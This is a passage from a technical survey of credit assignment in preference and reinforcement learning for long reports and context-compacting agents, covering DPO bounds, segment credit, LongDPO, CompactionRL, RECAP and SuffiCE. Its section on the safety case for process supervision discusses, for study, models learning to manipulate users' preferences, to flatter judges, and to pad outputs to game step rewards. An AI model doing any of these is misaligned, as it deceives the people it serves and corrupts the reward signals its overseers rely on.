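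Jia and colleagues extend their result to DPO. Let $\hat\pi$ be the model that DPO returns, $\Pi$ the set of models it chooses from, and $\mathcal{J}_\beta$ the average reward minus the drift penalty. Then

$$\mathcal{J}_\beta(\pi^*) - \mathcal{J}_\beta(\hat\pi) \;\lesssim\; H^{3/2}\,V e^{2V}\sqrt{\frac{\max_{\pi\in\Pi} C_{\text{sa}}(\pi)\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

This version assumes that verdicts follow the Bradley–Terry model, that the ideal model $\pi^*$ is in $\Pi$, and that $\beta$ times the log-ratio of any complete output lies between $-V$ and $V$. The factor $Ve^{2V}$, which is about 110,000 when $V$ is 5, comes from the Bradley–Terry model and appears throughout the theory of preference learning. When one output is far better than another, nearly every judge picks it, so we learn little from the verdicts about the size of the gap.

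### The theorem applied to text

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far. Just before report A ends, the state contains its first 23,999 tokens, and the last action adds the final one. The last state–action pair therefore contains the whole report. $C_{\text{sa}}$ has to cover that pair too, so it can't be smaller than $C_{\text{traj}}$. It can never be larger either, so the two are equal for text.

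Suppose a writer makes 30 yes-or-no choices. The choices in the data were made by coin toss, and the policy under study always makes the correct choice. If the state records only the position, each correct choice appears in half the data, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is 2. The complete correct sequence appears about once in a billion sequences, so $C_{\text{traj}}$ is $2^{30}$. In text, the state before the thirtieth choice includes the previous 29, so $C_{\text{sa}}$ is also $2^{30}$.

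Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in their discussion of DPO, writing that for token-level language models the measure "essentially reduces to trajectory-level concentrability". They suggest robotics as a setting where their bound helps, because a robot can reach the same state by different routes. The same limitation applies to their first theorem, although the paper introduces the question through language models. The argument about canceling errors also doesn't apply to language models, since two different openings never lead to the same state.

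The DPO bound stays finite for text because the log-ratios are limited. Under this limit, no model in $\Pi$ can be more than $e^{V/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference model to write any given output, which is about 22,000 times when $V$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1. The bound therefore relies on staying close to the reference model instead of on coverage of steps.

Defining the state more coarsely, for example as a short summary of the argument so far, would improve coverage because many openings would share a state. But the reward for a conclusion that contradicts a figure in the middle of the report depends on the exact figure, so a summary that omits the figure breaks the assumption that rewards depend only on the state and the action. For a long report, it is therefore hard to have both good coverage and a reward that adds up correctly.

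None of this shows that step labels are better for text. In the worst case, learning from step rewards requires the same coverage as learning from rewards on the finished output, so the theory gives similarly weak guarantees for both. It accounts only for how often each state appears in the data, which leaves out most of what makes step labels useful in practice. For example, a judge who has learned to recognize misquotations can recognize one even after an opening that nobody has written before.

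### Credit by resampling

Resampling new endings from the start and end of a segment, which can test an inherited label, can also supply credit for training. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, built a training method on this. They define the value $V(s)$ of an unfinished solution as the chance that the model's own continuation reaches the right answer, estimate it from a few continuations, and set the advantage of segment $k$ to the change in value across it:

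$$A_k = V(\text{text up to the end of segment } k) - V(\text{text up to its start})$$

This is the ordinary-average version of the ideal credit in DPO. Jia and colleagues prove that such changes in value are valid step rewards whichever policy writes the continuations, whereas rewarding each step with the value itself can favor the wrong policy. Take two reports that both start with a value of 0.5:

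| | After opening | After middle | Finished | Sum of values | Sum of changes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Report 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Report 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.5 |

The sum of values prefers the report that was promising for longest, while the sum of changes prefers the one that turned out best.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, the most common way to train reasoning models. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives every token in an answer the same advantage, based on how the answer's final reward compares with the group's. Guo and colleagues divided short solutions into segments by counting the tokens to which the model had given low probability, since the solution could have gone another way at those points. They estimated each value from nine continuations and applied the advantage only to the low-probability tokens.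 A 1.1-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 56.7% accuracy on GSM8K, compared with 45.7% when trained with GRPO.

Much of that 11-point gap doesn't depend on segment credit. GRPO reached 53.6% with the same restriction of updates to low-probability tokens, and segment credit applied to all tokens reached 55.0%. The gains from the two changes overlap, and segment credit added only about 3 points once both methods had the restriction. Segments containing two low-probability tokens did slightly better than segments containing five, and segments containing a hundred did much worse, so segment credit can work nearly as well as very fine credit if the segments are small enough.

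For longer solutions, they arranged the continuations in a tree, with six branches at each of three levels, so that every continuation also served as training text. Branches from the same point can be compared fairly because they share the preceding text. The table shows the percentage of 500 MATH problems that each 1.5-billion-parameter model solved within a given context length, after training with at most 4,000 tokens.

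| Context length at test | Before training | GRPO | Segment credit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 tokens | 56.6 | 62.0 | 73.6 |
| 4,000 | 74.0 | 75.2 | 82.8 |
| 32,000 | 83.8 | 84.0 | 84.8 |

The advantage almost disappears when the model has plenty of room to write. Segment credit seems mainly to have taught the model to reach the answer with fewer wasted steps, as Guo and colleagues also suspect. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that the model can solve harder problems.

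Resampling only requires generating text, which is a major advantage for a 24,000-token report because the training window doesn't limit finding the credit. However, it takes a lot of generation and judging. Nine continuations from the start and from each of the two segment boundaries total 432,000 tokens and produce 27 complete reports for someone to judge, perhaps by comparing each with report B. The estimates are also rough: with nine yes-or-no outcomes per value, the standard error of a change in value can be as high as 0.24, so the trainer would have to rely on errors averaging out over many reports. Even once the credit is known, training on a segment still requires the text before it.

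### Judges that learn to check steps from outcomes

Uesato's outcome-trained judge had accidentally learned to check steps, and Fan and colleagues set out to produce the same effect deliberately. Their judge reads a solution, reasons about it in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and then predicts whether the solution is right. The reward depends only on that last prediction. After training on 3,200 solutions labeled right or wrong, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench.

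The same test fills a gap in the evidence on DPO's implicit rewards. Yuan and colleagues' log-ratio method was good at picking out correct solutions, but even after retraining on 197,000 labeled solutions it scored only 41.5 at finding mistakes. Training seems to improve this score much more when the model writes out its reasoning. When Fan and colleagues had a chat model of the same size give its labels without reasoning first, training raised its score by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning.

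They also derive a condition for the effect. Let $D$ be the true outcome, $Y$ the true step labels, $Z$ the judge's written reasoning, $R$ what the judge has computed before it starts to reason, and $P_e$ its error rate on outcomes. Then

$$I(Z; Y \mid R) \;\ge\; H(D \mid R) - H_b(P_e) - H(D \mid Y, R)$$

The left side is the information, in bits, that the reasoning contains about the steps. The right side is the uncertainty about the outcome before reasoning, minus the uncertainty that corresponds to the judge's error rate, minus the uncertainty that would remain if every step label were known. Suppose two outcomes are equally likely at first (1 bit) and the judge ends up right 90% of the time (0.47 bits). In maths, knowing which steps are valid nearly determines whether the answer is right, so the last term might be 0.1, and the reasoning must then contain at least 0.43 bits about the steps.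 For a preference between two reports, knowing the quality of every section might still leave 0.6 bits of uncertainty about the outcome. The bound is then negative, so it doesn't guarantee that the reasoning contains any information about the sections.

The results on agents fit this. When the task was to find the first wrong step in an agent's use of tools, the same reasoning model improved only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues explain that agents often fail because they didn't do something, and that kind of failure can't be traced to a particular step.

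Better error-finding also helped surprisingly little with choosing between answers. When the reasoning model picked the best of eight solutions, its accuracy was 72.8% before training and 73.3% after. A trainer who only needs to judge the whole output therefore gains little from a model that judges each step. The benefit would have to come from using the step labels to assign credit.

### LongDPO

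The most direct test of part-level preferences in long writing comes from Ping, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *LongDPO*. They started from two models that Bai and colleagues' LongWriter data had taught to write long texts. Their method builds up a text in parts of at most 2,048 tokens:

1. The model writes four candidates for the next part, all following the same text.
2. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, reads the preceding text and scores each candidate from 1 to 5 on seven principles. A tree search uses the average scores to decide which candidates to extend, while giving some chances to those it has rarely tried.
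3. The larger model keeps a list of facts from the parts chosen so far, leaving out any that it believes to be false. It rejects a candidate that contradicts the list.
4. The highest-scoring consistent candidate becomes the chosen part, and a random one of the others becomes the rejected part.
5. If the chosen part has an average score of 2.5 or less, the larger model writes critiques of it, using a sibling that did better on some principle as an example. The original model then rewrites the part with up to three of the suggestions.

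Each pair of parts gets its own DPO loss. With $q$ as the request, $s_{<i}$ as the shared text before part $i$, and $s_w$ and $s_l$ as the chosen and rejected parts,

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_w \mid q, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_w \mid q, s_{<i})} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_l \mid q, s_{<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_l \mid q, s_{<i})}\right)$$

The normalizing terms cancel because both parts follow the same text, but they don't cancel for segments cut from two finished reports. For the comparison with plain DPO, the model wrote four complete responses to each request, and the best-scoring one was paired with one of the other three at random. Both methods used 2,500 requests from real users plus a standard set of chat preferences.

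GPT-4o then scored the quality of new texts out of 100. A separate length score shows how closely a text matched the requested length. These are the results for requests of 4,000 to 20,000 words:

| Model | Preference training | Quality | Length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 8 billion | None | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| | DPO | 80.9 | 81.1 |
| | LongDPO | 85.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen, 7 billion | None | 78.1 | 58.7 |
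| | DPO | 78.8 | 60.9 |
| | LongDPO | 85.4 | 71.1 |

LongDPO gained about 6 to 7 points in quality and plain DPO about 1 to 2. But LongDPO changes more than the size of the judged unit. Its chosen parts include rewrites guided by a model roughly nine times as large, and the DPO baseline had no rewrites. An ablation by Ping and colleagues suggests how much this matters:

| Training data | Llama quality | Qwen quality |
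| --- | --- | --- |
| Whole outputs (plain DPO) | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| Parts, no critiques | 79.5 | 80.2 |
| Parts, critiques by the model itself | 81.4 | 78.2 |
| Parts, critiques by the larger model | 81.9 | 83.2 |

The last two rows are averages over three score thresholds, with parts that score below the threshold being rewritten. Without critiques, judging parts did worse than plain DPO on Llama and slightly better on Qwen. With the larger model's critiques, Llama averaged 81.9, well below the headline 85.1. If the headline run is one of the three, the other two averaged about 80.4, which is no better than plain DPO.

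The sample is also small. The benchmark has 27 requests in this length range across two languages, according to Bai and colleagues, who made it, and Ping and colleagues used only the English ones. A few unusually good texts could move these averages by a point or more. Human raters preferred LongDPO's texts in 62 to 65% of comparisons, but the other texts came from the models before preference training, so these comparisons don't show whether LongDPO is better than DPO.

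Whole-output DPO can also do better than it did here. Bai and colleagues applied it to a 9-billion-parameter model, using 4,000 pairs of long texts and about 50,000 chat pairs. They too sampled four outputs and paired the best with one of the others at random, but their scores also counted how well the text matched the requested length. At lengths of 4,000 to 20,000 words, the quality score rose from 77.3 to 81.6 and the length score from 80.3 to 90.3. Ping and colleagues also tested Llama on a second benchmark, which asks for many specified items within one text of about 16,000 tokens. Plain DPO raised the share of items the model completed from 46.0% to 65.0%, and LongDPO raised it to 69.4%, so most of the improvement came without judging parts.

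A fair test would give the baseline the same help by having the larger model critique complete texts and the smaller model rewrite them. Until someone runs that test, LongDPO is good evidence that the combination of search, critique and shared prefixes works, but weak evidence that judging parts is better in itself.

It also doesn't test training with a window shorter than the text. The search went four levels deep, so a text had at most 8,192 tokens, and the training window held 32,768. Complete texts would have fit, so the model trained on every part with all its preceding text. With an 8,000-token window, the last third of a 24,000-token report would lose its preceding text unless the trainer carried that text forward, for example as stored keys and values.

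### What a judge of parts can miss

A judge who sees only one part can't tell whether the conclusion contradicts the middle or whether the same point appears in every section. Bai and colleagues saw mild repetition when GPT-4o wrote texts section by section. The texts sometimes restated earlier paragraphs and often added summaries. A summary at the end of a section looks like good practice to anyone who reads only that section, but a report with ten of them is tedious.

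LongDPO's judge reads the preceding text and checks a list of facts, which should catch many contradictions. In one example, a diary had to mention a farmers' market every five weeks from week 10. The original model left it out in week 15, but the trained model included it. However, most of Llama's gain in quality came from clarity, breadth and depth, and reading experience. Coherence, the criterion that depends most on the whole text, was not among the main improvements. This is what one would expect if judges of parts mostly reward qualities visible in parts. A judge who reads forward also can't know whether an idea introduced on page two will matter on page forty.

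Rewards for parts can also be gamed. According to *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026), training a model to maximize total step reward is safe only if the actions that maximize it also lead to the best final outcome. If the step rewards rank a worse action above a better one, a perfectly trained model will choose the worse one. Potential-based shaping always meets this condition, but scoring each section for clarity may not, since a model could raise its total by adding clear but unnecessary sections.

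How serious this is depends on how the trainer uses the judge. In LongDPO the judge only picks among four candidates, all written before training, so the model can't search for text that fools the judge. Reinforcement learning against the same judge would let the model do so at every update.

Resampling avoids most of both problems. The judge reads only finished reports, so a contradiction or a tedious series of summaries lowers the score, and the change in value shows which segment made that flaw more likely. If the middle of report B gives a wrong figure that later sections usually contradict, the value falls there, before any contradiction appears. Anyone able to generate the extra text may do better to ask how to trace a judgment of the whole report back to its parts, since each part can get credit without being judged separately.

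### The safety case for judging the process

A separate argument for process supervision has little to do with accuracy. Training on outcomes rewards whatever leads to a good result, including methods the trainer would reject. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to steer them toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. If the trainer instead rewards each action according to someone's opinion of that action, the assistant gets no reward for later changes in its users. Their experiments did not test this argument, because the maths problems gave the models no opportunity for such behavior. They also expect outcome training to encourage bad methods less in maths than elsewhere, because bad reasoning rarely leads to a right answer, whereas manipulating users may well satisfy them.

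Lightman and colleagues add that safer methods sometimes make models less capable, a loss known as an alignment tax. They report a negative tax in their experiments, since the safer method also worked better. That was an advantage in 2023, but it is less clear today because outcome-trained judges can match or beat judges trained on human step labels.

More recent work supports the worry that outcome training can encourage shortcuts. When Fan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to judge solutions, its outcome reward kept rising as it got better at predicting whether a solution was right, but its ability to find the wrong step peaked early and then declined. A version of the model that had already learned to reason step by step from DeepSeek-R1 didn't have this problem, and in their other runs the two abilities mostly improved together. So outcome training doesn't always encourage shortcuts,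 but a trainer who looks only at the outcome score would miss the cases where it does. *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization* (2026) argues that step supervision rules out such shortcuts altogether, though in practice that would require a judge who recognizes every unsound step.

The safety argument also applies to fewer methods than the term "process supervision" suggests, because it depends on the judge evaluating each part on its merits, without regard to its effects. Resampling instead credits a part by how well continuations from it score. If report A opens with flattery that makes judges more generous at the end, continuations from that opening will score higher, and the flattery will receive a positive advantage. Resampling assigns credit more finely than a whole-output preference does, but it creates the same incentive to flatter. A judge who assesses the opening only for accuracy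 would give the flattery no credit, unless it influenced that judge too.

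## How do agents that outlast their context window share out one reward?

Reinforcement learning usually gives each attempt at a task a score instead of asking a judge to choose between two texts. GRPO turns those scores into comparisons anyway, since the advantage of each attempt depends on how its reward $R_i$ compares with the rewards of the other attempts in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

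When two attempts earn unequal rewards, GRPO gives the better one an advantage of +1 and the worse one −1, because the mean lies halfway between the rewards and the standard deviation is half the gap. (Software that divides by one less than the number of attempts gives ±0.71.) The size of the gap has no effect, so rewards of 1 and 0 lead to the same advantages as rewards of 0.51 and 0.49. The advantages therefore show only which attempt was better, as does a preference for report A over report B. Using that preference in GRPO would push the probability of every token in A up and every token in B down with equal strength, as DPO does in its first step. After that, DPO's push fades as the margin grows, while in GRPO the updated model writes new attempts.

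### How compaction cuts up an attempt

In CompactionRL, Li and colleagues gave their larger model a window of 80,000 tokens. The agent compacts its context when fewer than 10,240 tokens remain in the window. It can do this three times, so one attempt can fill up to four windows, or 320,000 tokens.

The trainer can't join the pieces back into one long text, because the agent wrote its later actions after reading the summary, not the full history. Each rewrite of the context therefore starts a new training segment, which the trainer has to present with the context the agent actually saw.

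*Open Pareto-frontier 35B Intelligence for Co-work* (Accio Team, 2026) describes the training of Occamy-1.0, an agent for office work. A chat log is not an exact record, because converting tokens to text and back can change them, and the software around the model can reformat earlier messages. So the team's system stores the tokens themselves. It also excludes an attempt from training if the context changed in a way that the software did not declare.

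The agent also writes the summaries, so they need credit too, and its success depends heavily on them. Li and colleagues kept the same agent and changed only the model that summarized its work. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems, the agent solved 49.0% of the problems with the weakest summarizer and 55.5% with the best. In one failed attempt, the summary described a database failure as current although a later test had succeeded, so the agent kept debugging a problem that no longer existed.

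### The whole advantage for every segment

The simplest rule gives every segment the advantage of the whole attempt. SUPO, which Lu and colleagues introduced in 2025, works this way, and *Self-Credit* (2026) calls SUPO's objective uniform credit. In describing its own rerun of SUPO, *ContextPilot* (2026) explains that the agent writes its own summaries and that training optimizes them jointly with its tool use.

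A copied advantage looks like an inherited label, which can point the wrong way however much data the trainer collects. In reinforcement learning, copying has a better justification. The gradient of the average reward $J$ is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[(R-b)\sum_{s}\sum_{i}\nabla\log\pi(y_{s,i}\mid x_{s,i})\Big]$$

Here $y_{s,i}$ is token $i$ of segment $s$, $x_{s,i}$ is the context in which the agent wrote it, and $b$ is a baseline that does not depend on what the agent did in this attempt. Every token, including those in the summaries, has the same coefficient.

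Suppose an agent does excellent work in its first window, writes a mediocre summary and succeeds anyway. The summary gets a positive advantage that it didn't earn. But most other summaries the agent could have written there would also have led to success and received the same advantage. Probabilities must add up to 1, so pushing all the alternatives up equally changes nothing. On average, the update reflects only how much this summary changed the outcome compared with the alternatives.

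The argument requires fresh attempts from the current model, so it doesn't cover training that reuses a fixed set of finished reports. The noise also remains. An agent almost never reaches exactly the same context twice, so the unearned credit cancels out only over a great many attempts.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show in *AutoCompact* that uniform credit can work. Their coding agent decides when to compact its context. First, a stronger model corrected the base model's bad compaction decisions, summaries and next actions before they took effect. The researchers fine-tuned the base model on 1,052 of these corrected attempts, then trained it using GRPO with task success as the only reward. On SWE-bench Verified, the base model solved 30.4% of tasks, the fine-tuned model 32.2% and the model after GRPO 39.6%.

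They also reran CompactionRL, which reached 32.7%. The comparison can't show which credit rule is better, because the rerun had to compact at 16,000 tokens, while AutoCompact had a 256,000-token window. Zhang and colleagues also limited training attempts to 50 steps and 32,000 tokens, so each reward covered far less text than in Li and colleagues' experiments.

### When cutting changes the weights

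Ma, Aster and colleagues (2026) point out in *Traverse* that splitting can also change how much each attempt counts. Suppose the model makes 8 attempts at a task and compaction splits one of them into 5 segments. The batch now holds 12 training samples. If the trainer averages the loss over samples, the split attempt gets 42% of the weight instead of 12.5%, and each of the other seven gets 8%.

Giving every segment its attempt's full advantage can upset the balance between success and failure. If four attempts succeed and four fail, the advantages are +1 and −1 and average zero. If one of the failures has five segments and every other attempt has one, the average over the 12 samples is (4 − 3 − 5)/12, or −0.33. Training on the batch then mostly discourages what the agent did in that one attempt, including compacting its context. If the long attempt had succeeded, training would have encouraged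 the same behavior too strongly.

Still, 42% may not be too much, because the gradient formula is a sum over tokens, so an attempt with five times as many tokens should supply five times as many terms. Short segments cause a clearer distortion. If a 1,000-token summary and a 20,000-token stretch of work each count as one sample, each token of the summary has 20 times the weight of a token of the work.

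CompactionRL and AutoCompact avoid this by averaging over all tokens in the batch. *RECAP* (Jiang, Brbic and Moor, 2026) and *SuffiCE* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) average within each complete attempt first and then across attempts. The table shows how each rule affects the five-segment attempt if all 12 segments have the same number of trained tokens.

| How the trainer averages the loss | Weight of the split attempt | Effect of a short summary segment |
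| --- | --- | --- |
| Over segments | 42% | Each of its tokens counts for more |
| Over tokens | 42% | None |
| Within each attempt, then over attempts | 12.5% | None |
| Last segment of each attempt only | 12.5% | Not trained |

Averaging over all tokens gives every token the same weight, wherever the attempts are cut, but long attempts still have more influence than short ones. Averaging within each attempt first gives all attempts equal influence, but makes each token of a long attempt count for less than each token of a short one.

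### Discounting by the tokens still to come

Li and colleagues train their agent with PPO, an older form of reinforcement learning. The agent makes one attempt at each task instead of a group of attempts, so training never has to wait for the slowest attempt in a group. A second model, the critic, predicts the final reward from the current context.

Let $V(x_t)$ be the critic's prediction at token $t$ and $r_t$ the reward there, which is zero everywhere except at the end. The surprise at each token is

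$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(x_{t+1}) - V(x_t)$$

and the advantage adds up this surprise and all later ones with shrinking weights:

$$A_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ reduces the value of distant rewards, and $\lambda$ determines how far ahead the sum effectively extends. A reward that arrives $d$ tokens later has weight $(\gamma\lambda)^d$.

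Now let compaction cut the attempt. Segment $s$ has $n_s$ trained tokens, and $N_{>s}$ trained tokens come after it. From token $i$ of the segment, the end of the attempt is $n_s - i + N_{>s}$ tokens away, so the final reward should have weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}+n_s-i}$. But a trainer who processes each segment separately and puts the shared reward at its end gives it weight $(\gamma\lambda)^{n_s-i}$, as if the task had ended there. The missing factor is $(\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}$, and CompactionRL multiplies the segment's own advantage by it:

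$$\hat A_{s,i} = (\gamma\lambda)^{N_{>s}}\,A^{\text{local}}_{s,i}$$

The size of the discount depends on the settings. Li and colleagues set $\gamma$ to 1 and $\lambda$ to $1 - 1/(1.5\,l)$, where $l$ is "the response length", so for long texts the factor is close to $e^{-N_{>s}/(1.5\,l)}$. The response length could mean the length of the whole attempt or of one segment, and the discount differs greatly between the two. The table applies both readings to an attempt with four equal segments, and compares them with uniform credit and with training on the last segment alone.

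| Rule | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform credit | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Discount, $l$ = whole attempt | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.85 | 1 |
| Discount, $l$ = one segment | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 1 |
| Last segment only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The factor gives the final reward the right weight, but it also shrinks everything else in the segment. Suppose the agent deletes an important file in its first window and the critic's prediction drops from 0.8 to 0.3. The full calculation would assign the whole −0.5 to that action, because the drop comes immediately. The factor reduces this to −0.30 or −0.07, depending on how one interprets the formula. Li and colleagues describe their formula as an approximation. An exact version would have to work backwards from the last segment, so the trainer could no longer process segments in parallel.

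The factor is always positive, so it can shrink credit but can't make it negative. A useless detour in a successful attempt gets a negative advantage only if the critic predicts a lower reward after it. This is the main benefit of a critic over group comparisons, because the critic's baseline depends on the context at each point, including the summary from which the agent resumed.

### What the CompactionRL experiments show

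The ablations used GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model. Terminal-Bench 2.0 consists of command-line tasks. Each figure is the percentage of tasks solved on the first attempt, with the standard deviation over three evaluation runs.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 59.8 ± 1.9 | 21.3 ± 1.6 |
| SUPO | 61.8 ± 1.8 | 21.3 ± 0.9 |
| CompactionRL | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 26.2 ± 2.1 |
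| Without the discount across segments | 63.0 ± 1.4 | 22.5 ± 2.4 |
| Without averaging over tokens | 60.0 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 2.4 |
| Without training the summaries | 64.5 ± 2.4 | 21.7 ± 2.8 |

How the trainer averages the loss seems to matter most. Training brought almost no gain without averaging over tokens, which fits the worry that short summaries get too much weight. The discount across segments added 3.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. The comparison with SUPO is weaker evidence about credit assignment, because SUPO also lacks the critic and compares attempts in groups.

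These differences are less certain than the small standard deviations suggest. Li and colleagues tested on a random 200 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so 3.4 points is about 7 tasks. The choice of tasks alone gives a score near 66% a standard error of about 3 points, though comparisons between variants are more reliable because all of them were tested on the same tasks. The standard deviations measure how much scores vary when one trained model is tested repeatedly, so they leave out variation between training runs. Li and colleagues repeated the training of CompactionRL with two random seeds and report similar performance, but they report no such check for the ablations.

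They also trained the same model without compaction in a 160,000-token window, which should avoid the problem of cuts. It solved 64.0% of the SWE-bench tasks in a window of that size, against 66.4% for CompactionRL with compaction. The difference is about five tasks, and CompactionRL could use up to 320,000 tokens per attempt. When both models used compaction under the same limits, the one trained in the long window scored 62.8 ± 2.8.

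Li and colleagues acknowledge that CompactionRL's gains don't transfer consistently to work without compaction. In a single window of 160,000 tokens, the CompactionRL model fell to 61.8%.

### Training only the last segment

Ma and colleagues came to a very different conclusion with a 35-billion-parameter web-search agent. The agent calls a tool, Seal Memory, to replace its context with a structured summary. They first gave every segment the same credit, which they consider common among methods that restructure an attempt around changes of context. One of their examples is Memory as Action, a method for agents that curate their own context. Training became unstable, so they trained only the segment after the last summary.

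One argument against giving every segment equal credit is that the last segment is closest to the result. An agent may spend two windows following a false lead and succeed only because its final summary left out the misleading evidence. Equal credit would reward the segments that followed the false lead. In a failed attempt, it would penalize the early segments even if they collected useful evidence before the agent committed to a wrong answer.

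They compared the rules on 185 questions from BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard web searches, and on WideSearch, which asks for large tables of facts. The BrowseComp figures are averages over three attempts. The WideSearch scores measure the accuracy of individual table entries, and the first was calculated from the gain Ma and colleagues report.

| Training | BrowseComp, 185 questions | WideSearch |
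| --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning on examples only | 60.4 | 63.2 |
| Then all segments, uniform credit | 51.7 | 66.2 |
| Then all segments, each attempt given equal weight | 57.8 | 59.5 |
| Then the last segment only | 65.2 | 71.1 |

Crediting only the last segment did best on both benchmarks, but uniform credit wasn't always harmful, since it raised the WideSearch score by 3 points. Giving each attempt equal weight helped on BrowseComp and hurt on WideSearch. Ma and colleagues conclude that correcting the weights is not enough by itself. That seems right, but the mixed results also suggest that some of the differences may be due to random variation between training runs.

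The two versions that trained on all segments failed in opposite ways. With uniform credit, the agent improved at first, but then it called Seal Memory later and later until it almost stopped using it, and more of its attempts ended because the context was full. Ma and colleagues call this Seal Collapse. When each attempt had equal weight, accuracy began to fall around step 20. The agent then called Seal Memory earlier and more often, and it kept repeating searches.

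When only the last segment is trained, reinforcement learning never directly rewards a well-timed call to Seal Memory or a good summary, because a successful call always ends a segment and so never falls in the last one. The agent learns about timing indirectly, because a segment that fills its context without a call or an answer becomes the last segment and earns a penalty. It has to learn to write summaries from the earlier fine-tuning, for which Ma and colleagues used filtered examples from a stronger model.

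### A signal for the summary itself

All these rules score a summary by the result of the whole attempt. RECAP (Jiang et al.) adds a signal that arrives much sooner, based on the idea that a good summary should leave the agent's next actions unchanged.

To measure the change, they take the text that the agent wrote after a compaction and have the same model score it twice, once after the summary and once after the history that the summary replaced. If $\tilde h$ is the compacted context, $h$ the original one and $s$ the text written since the compaction, the distortion at each token is

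$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid \tilde h, s)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid h, s)\big)$$

The distortion is zero if the model predicts the same next token in both cases, and it grows as the predictions move apart. In practice, Jiang and colleagues estimate it from the tokens that the agent actually wrote. The measure supplies two signals, which they add to the ordinary advantage from the task:

1. The summary gets the average distortion of the following segment as a penalty, compared with that of other attempts at the same task.
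2. Each token written after the compaction gets its own advantage, $\log \pi(a \mid h, s) - \log \pi(a \mid \tilde h, s)$, which is positive if the original history would have made the token more likely.

Suppose the summary omits a file path, and the agent starts searching for the file again. The first token of that search might have a probability of 0.5 after the summary but 0.01 after the original history, which includes the path. The token's advantage is then $\log(0.01/0.5)$, or −3.9 before scaling. Scoring the text with the original history requires an input longer than the working window, but it takes only a forward pass, which needs much less memory than training.

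Jiang and colleagues tested RECAP on a 4-billion-parameter model with a 32,000-token window and up to three compactions. BrowseComp-Plus asks search questions about a fixed collection of documents.

| Training | BrowseComp-Plus | SWE-bench Verified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 40.7 | 45.8 |
| GRPO, task reward only | 58.2 | 46.8 |
| With the summary signal | 56.7 | 47.9 |
| With the signal on later tokens | 60.3 | 47.1 |
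| RECAP, both signals | 62.8 | 51.1 |
| GRPO in a 128,000-token window, no compaction | 63.8 | 55.5 |

RECAP gained 4.6 and 4.3 points over GRPO with the same window. Judging the summary directly did not help much on its own, and it lowered the BrowseComp-Plus score by 1.5 points. Most of the SWE-bench gain appeared only when the agent was also trained to imitate, in its later actions, a model with the full history.

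The gain on SWE-bench Verified also depends on how much weight the new signals get. Jiang and colleagues chose a weight of 0.03 because it did best on 100 validation problems, where the model solved 44 with it and 43 with a weight of 1.0. On the test itself, weights of 0.1 and 0.3 gave 46.3% and 46.5%, no better than GRPO. On BrowseComp-Plus, all four weights gave higher scores than GRPO, from 60.0% to 62.8%. The gain there depends less on the weight, although it was measured on 150 questions.

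RECAP doesn't penalize earlier summaries for later distortion. If the first summary loses a fact that the agent needs only after the second compaction, the original context for the second comparison already lacks that fact. RECAP then detects no distortion, and only the task reward can penalize the first summary for the loss.

SuffiCE uses nearly the same measure but collects the actions before the summary takes effect. When the context reaches its limit, the agent writes a summary and then sets it aside for three more turns, working from the full history. The trainer checks how likely those three turns would have been after the summary instead:

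$$R_{\text{summary}} = \log \pi(\text{three turns} \mid \text{summary}) - \log \pi(\text{three turns} \mid \text{full history})$$

Both terms are averages per token. If the agent opens the right file with probability 0.8 given the full history, but only 0.1 given the summary, the difference in log-probability is −2.1. SuffiCE is therefore good at detecting information that the agent needed and the summary left out. RECAP uses what the agent did after the compaction, so it is better at detecting actions that only make sense for an agent that has forgotten something, such as a repeated search.

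A summary that copied the whole history would get a perfect score, so Xue and colleagues penalize summaries longer than 512 tokens. They compare the scores of all summaries written for the same task, which provides a signal even when every attempt fails. This matters early in training, when the agent summarizes badly and seldom succeeds. With Qwen3-4B on WebShop, a simulated online shop, GRPO scored 82.9 without compaction and 77.1 with it, while SuffiCE reached 84.4.

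Xue and colleagues compared SuffiCE with their own versions of SUPO and CompactionRL. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, and SciWorld simulates simple science experiments.

| Model | Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | SUPO | 81.0 | 77.1 | 72.8 |
| | CompactionRL | 79.3 | 78.4 | 75.8 |
| | SuffiCE | 87.6 | 84.4 | 79.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SUPO | 94.3 | 86.4 | 81.5 |
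| | CompactionRL | 95.7 | 84.8 | 80.4 |
| | SuffiCE | 97.1 | 89.0 | 85.1 |

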